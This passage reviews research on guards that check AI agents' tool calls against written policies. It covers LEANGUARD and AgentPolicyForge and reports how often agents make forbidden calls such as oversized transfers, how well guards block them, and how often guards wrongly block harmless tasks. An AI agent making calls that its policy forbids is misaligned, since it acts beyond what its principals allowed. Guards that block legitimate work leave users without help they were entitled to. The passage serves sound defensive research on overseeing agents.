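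*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) extends coded checks with rules that can examine a call's arguments, the current data and earlier events. The guard refuses a call if a value is missing. In customer-service tasks, agents without the guard made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. Agents with the guard made none, as expected, since it enforces those same rules. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second benchmark, the researchers gave the agents permission to read but not to write. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%.

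Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, tested whether a trained model can do this checking from the policy text. In their definition, a call breaks the policy if at least one of these is true:

- The tool is not on the permitted list.
- The arguments or the current data fail a condition, such as a limit of 500 dollars per transfer.
- The call reaches a resource outside the permitted set.

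Every violation in the tests uses a permitted tool, so checking only the tool's name would catch none of them. The rules come from ten families, including limits on amounts, forbidden hours, access only to one's own records, and a second approval for large sums. To produce the test cases, one model wrote requests meant to lead an agent into a violation, along with harmless requests for comparison. A second model, which hadn't seen the policy, proposed the tool calls.

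The researchers trained the guard, a version of Qwen3-14B, over ten rounds on new examples, including violations it had missed and harmless calls it had blocked. They then tested it on 1,070 cases from familiar groups of scenarios and 304 from new groups. Each cell gives the familiar groups first:

| | Violating cases that got through | Harmless cases refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
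| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Untrained guard | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

The trained guard reduced successful attacks by 44% (about 6.5 percentage points) in the familiar groups and 40% (about 5 points) in the new ones, compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt. An organisation could use both methods, but they were tested under different conditions. The prompted agent could change its plan, while the guard judged fixed calls from an agent that didn't know the policy.

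The guard could also answer "verify", but only "block" stopped a call in the main test. If "verify" also counts as a block, the untrained guard misses 3.2% of the violating cases in the familiar groups and blocks 14.6% of the harmless cases, while the trained guard misses 3.0% and blocks 12.5%. Much of the benefit of training therefore came from changing "verify" answers to "block". The untrained guard had already flagged most of the violations, but its "verify" answers left the decision for later, as Yan's participants did when they wrote their rules.

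Even after training, the guard let through about one in 12 violating cases. A program is the obvious alternative for rules like these, because Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that a coded rule could judge with certainty. But they didn't compare their guard with a full set of coded rules, and some of their checks used results available only after the call had run. A trained guard is more useful for a policy that exists only as prose or has conditions a program can't test.
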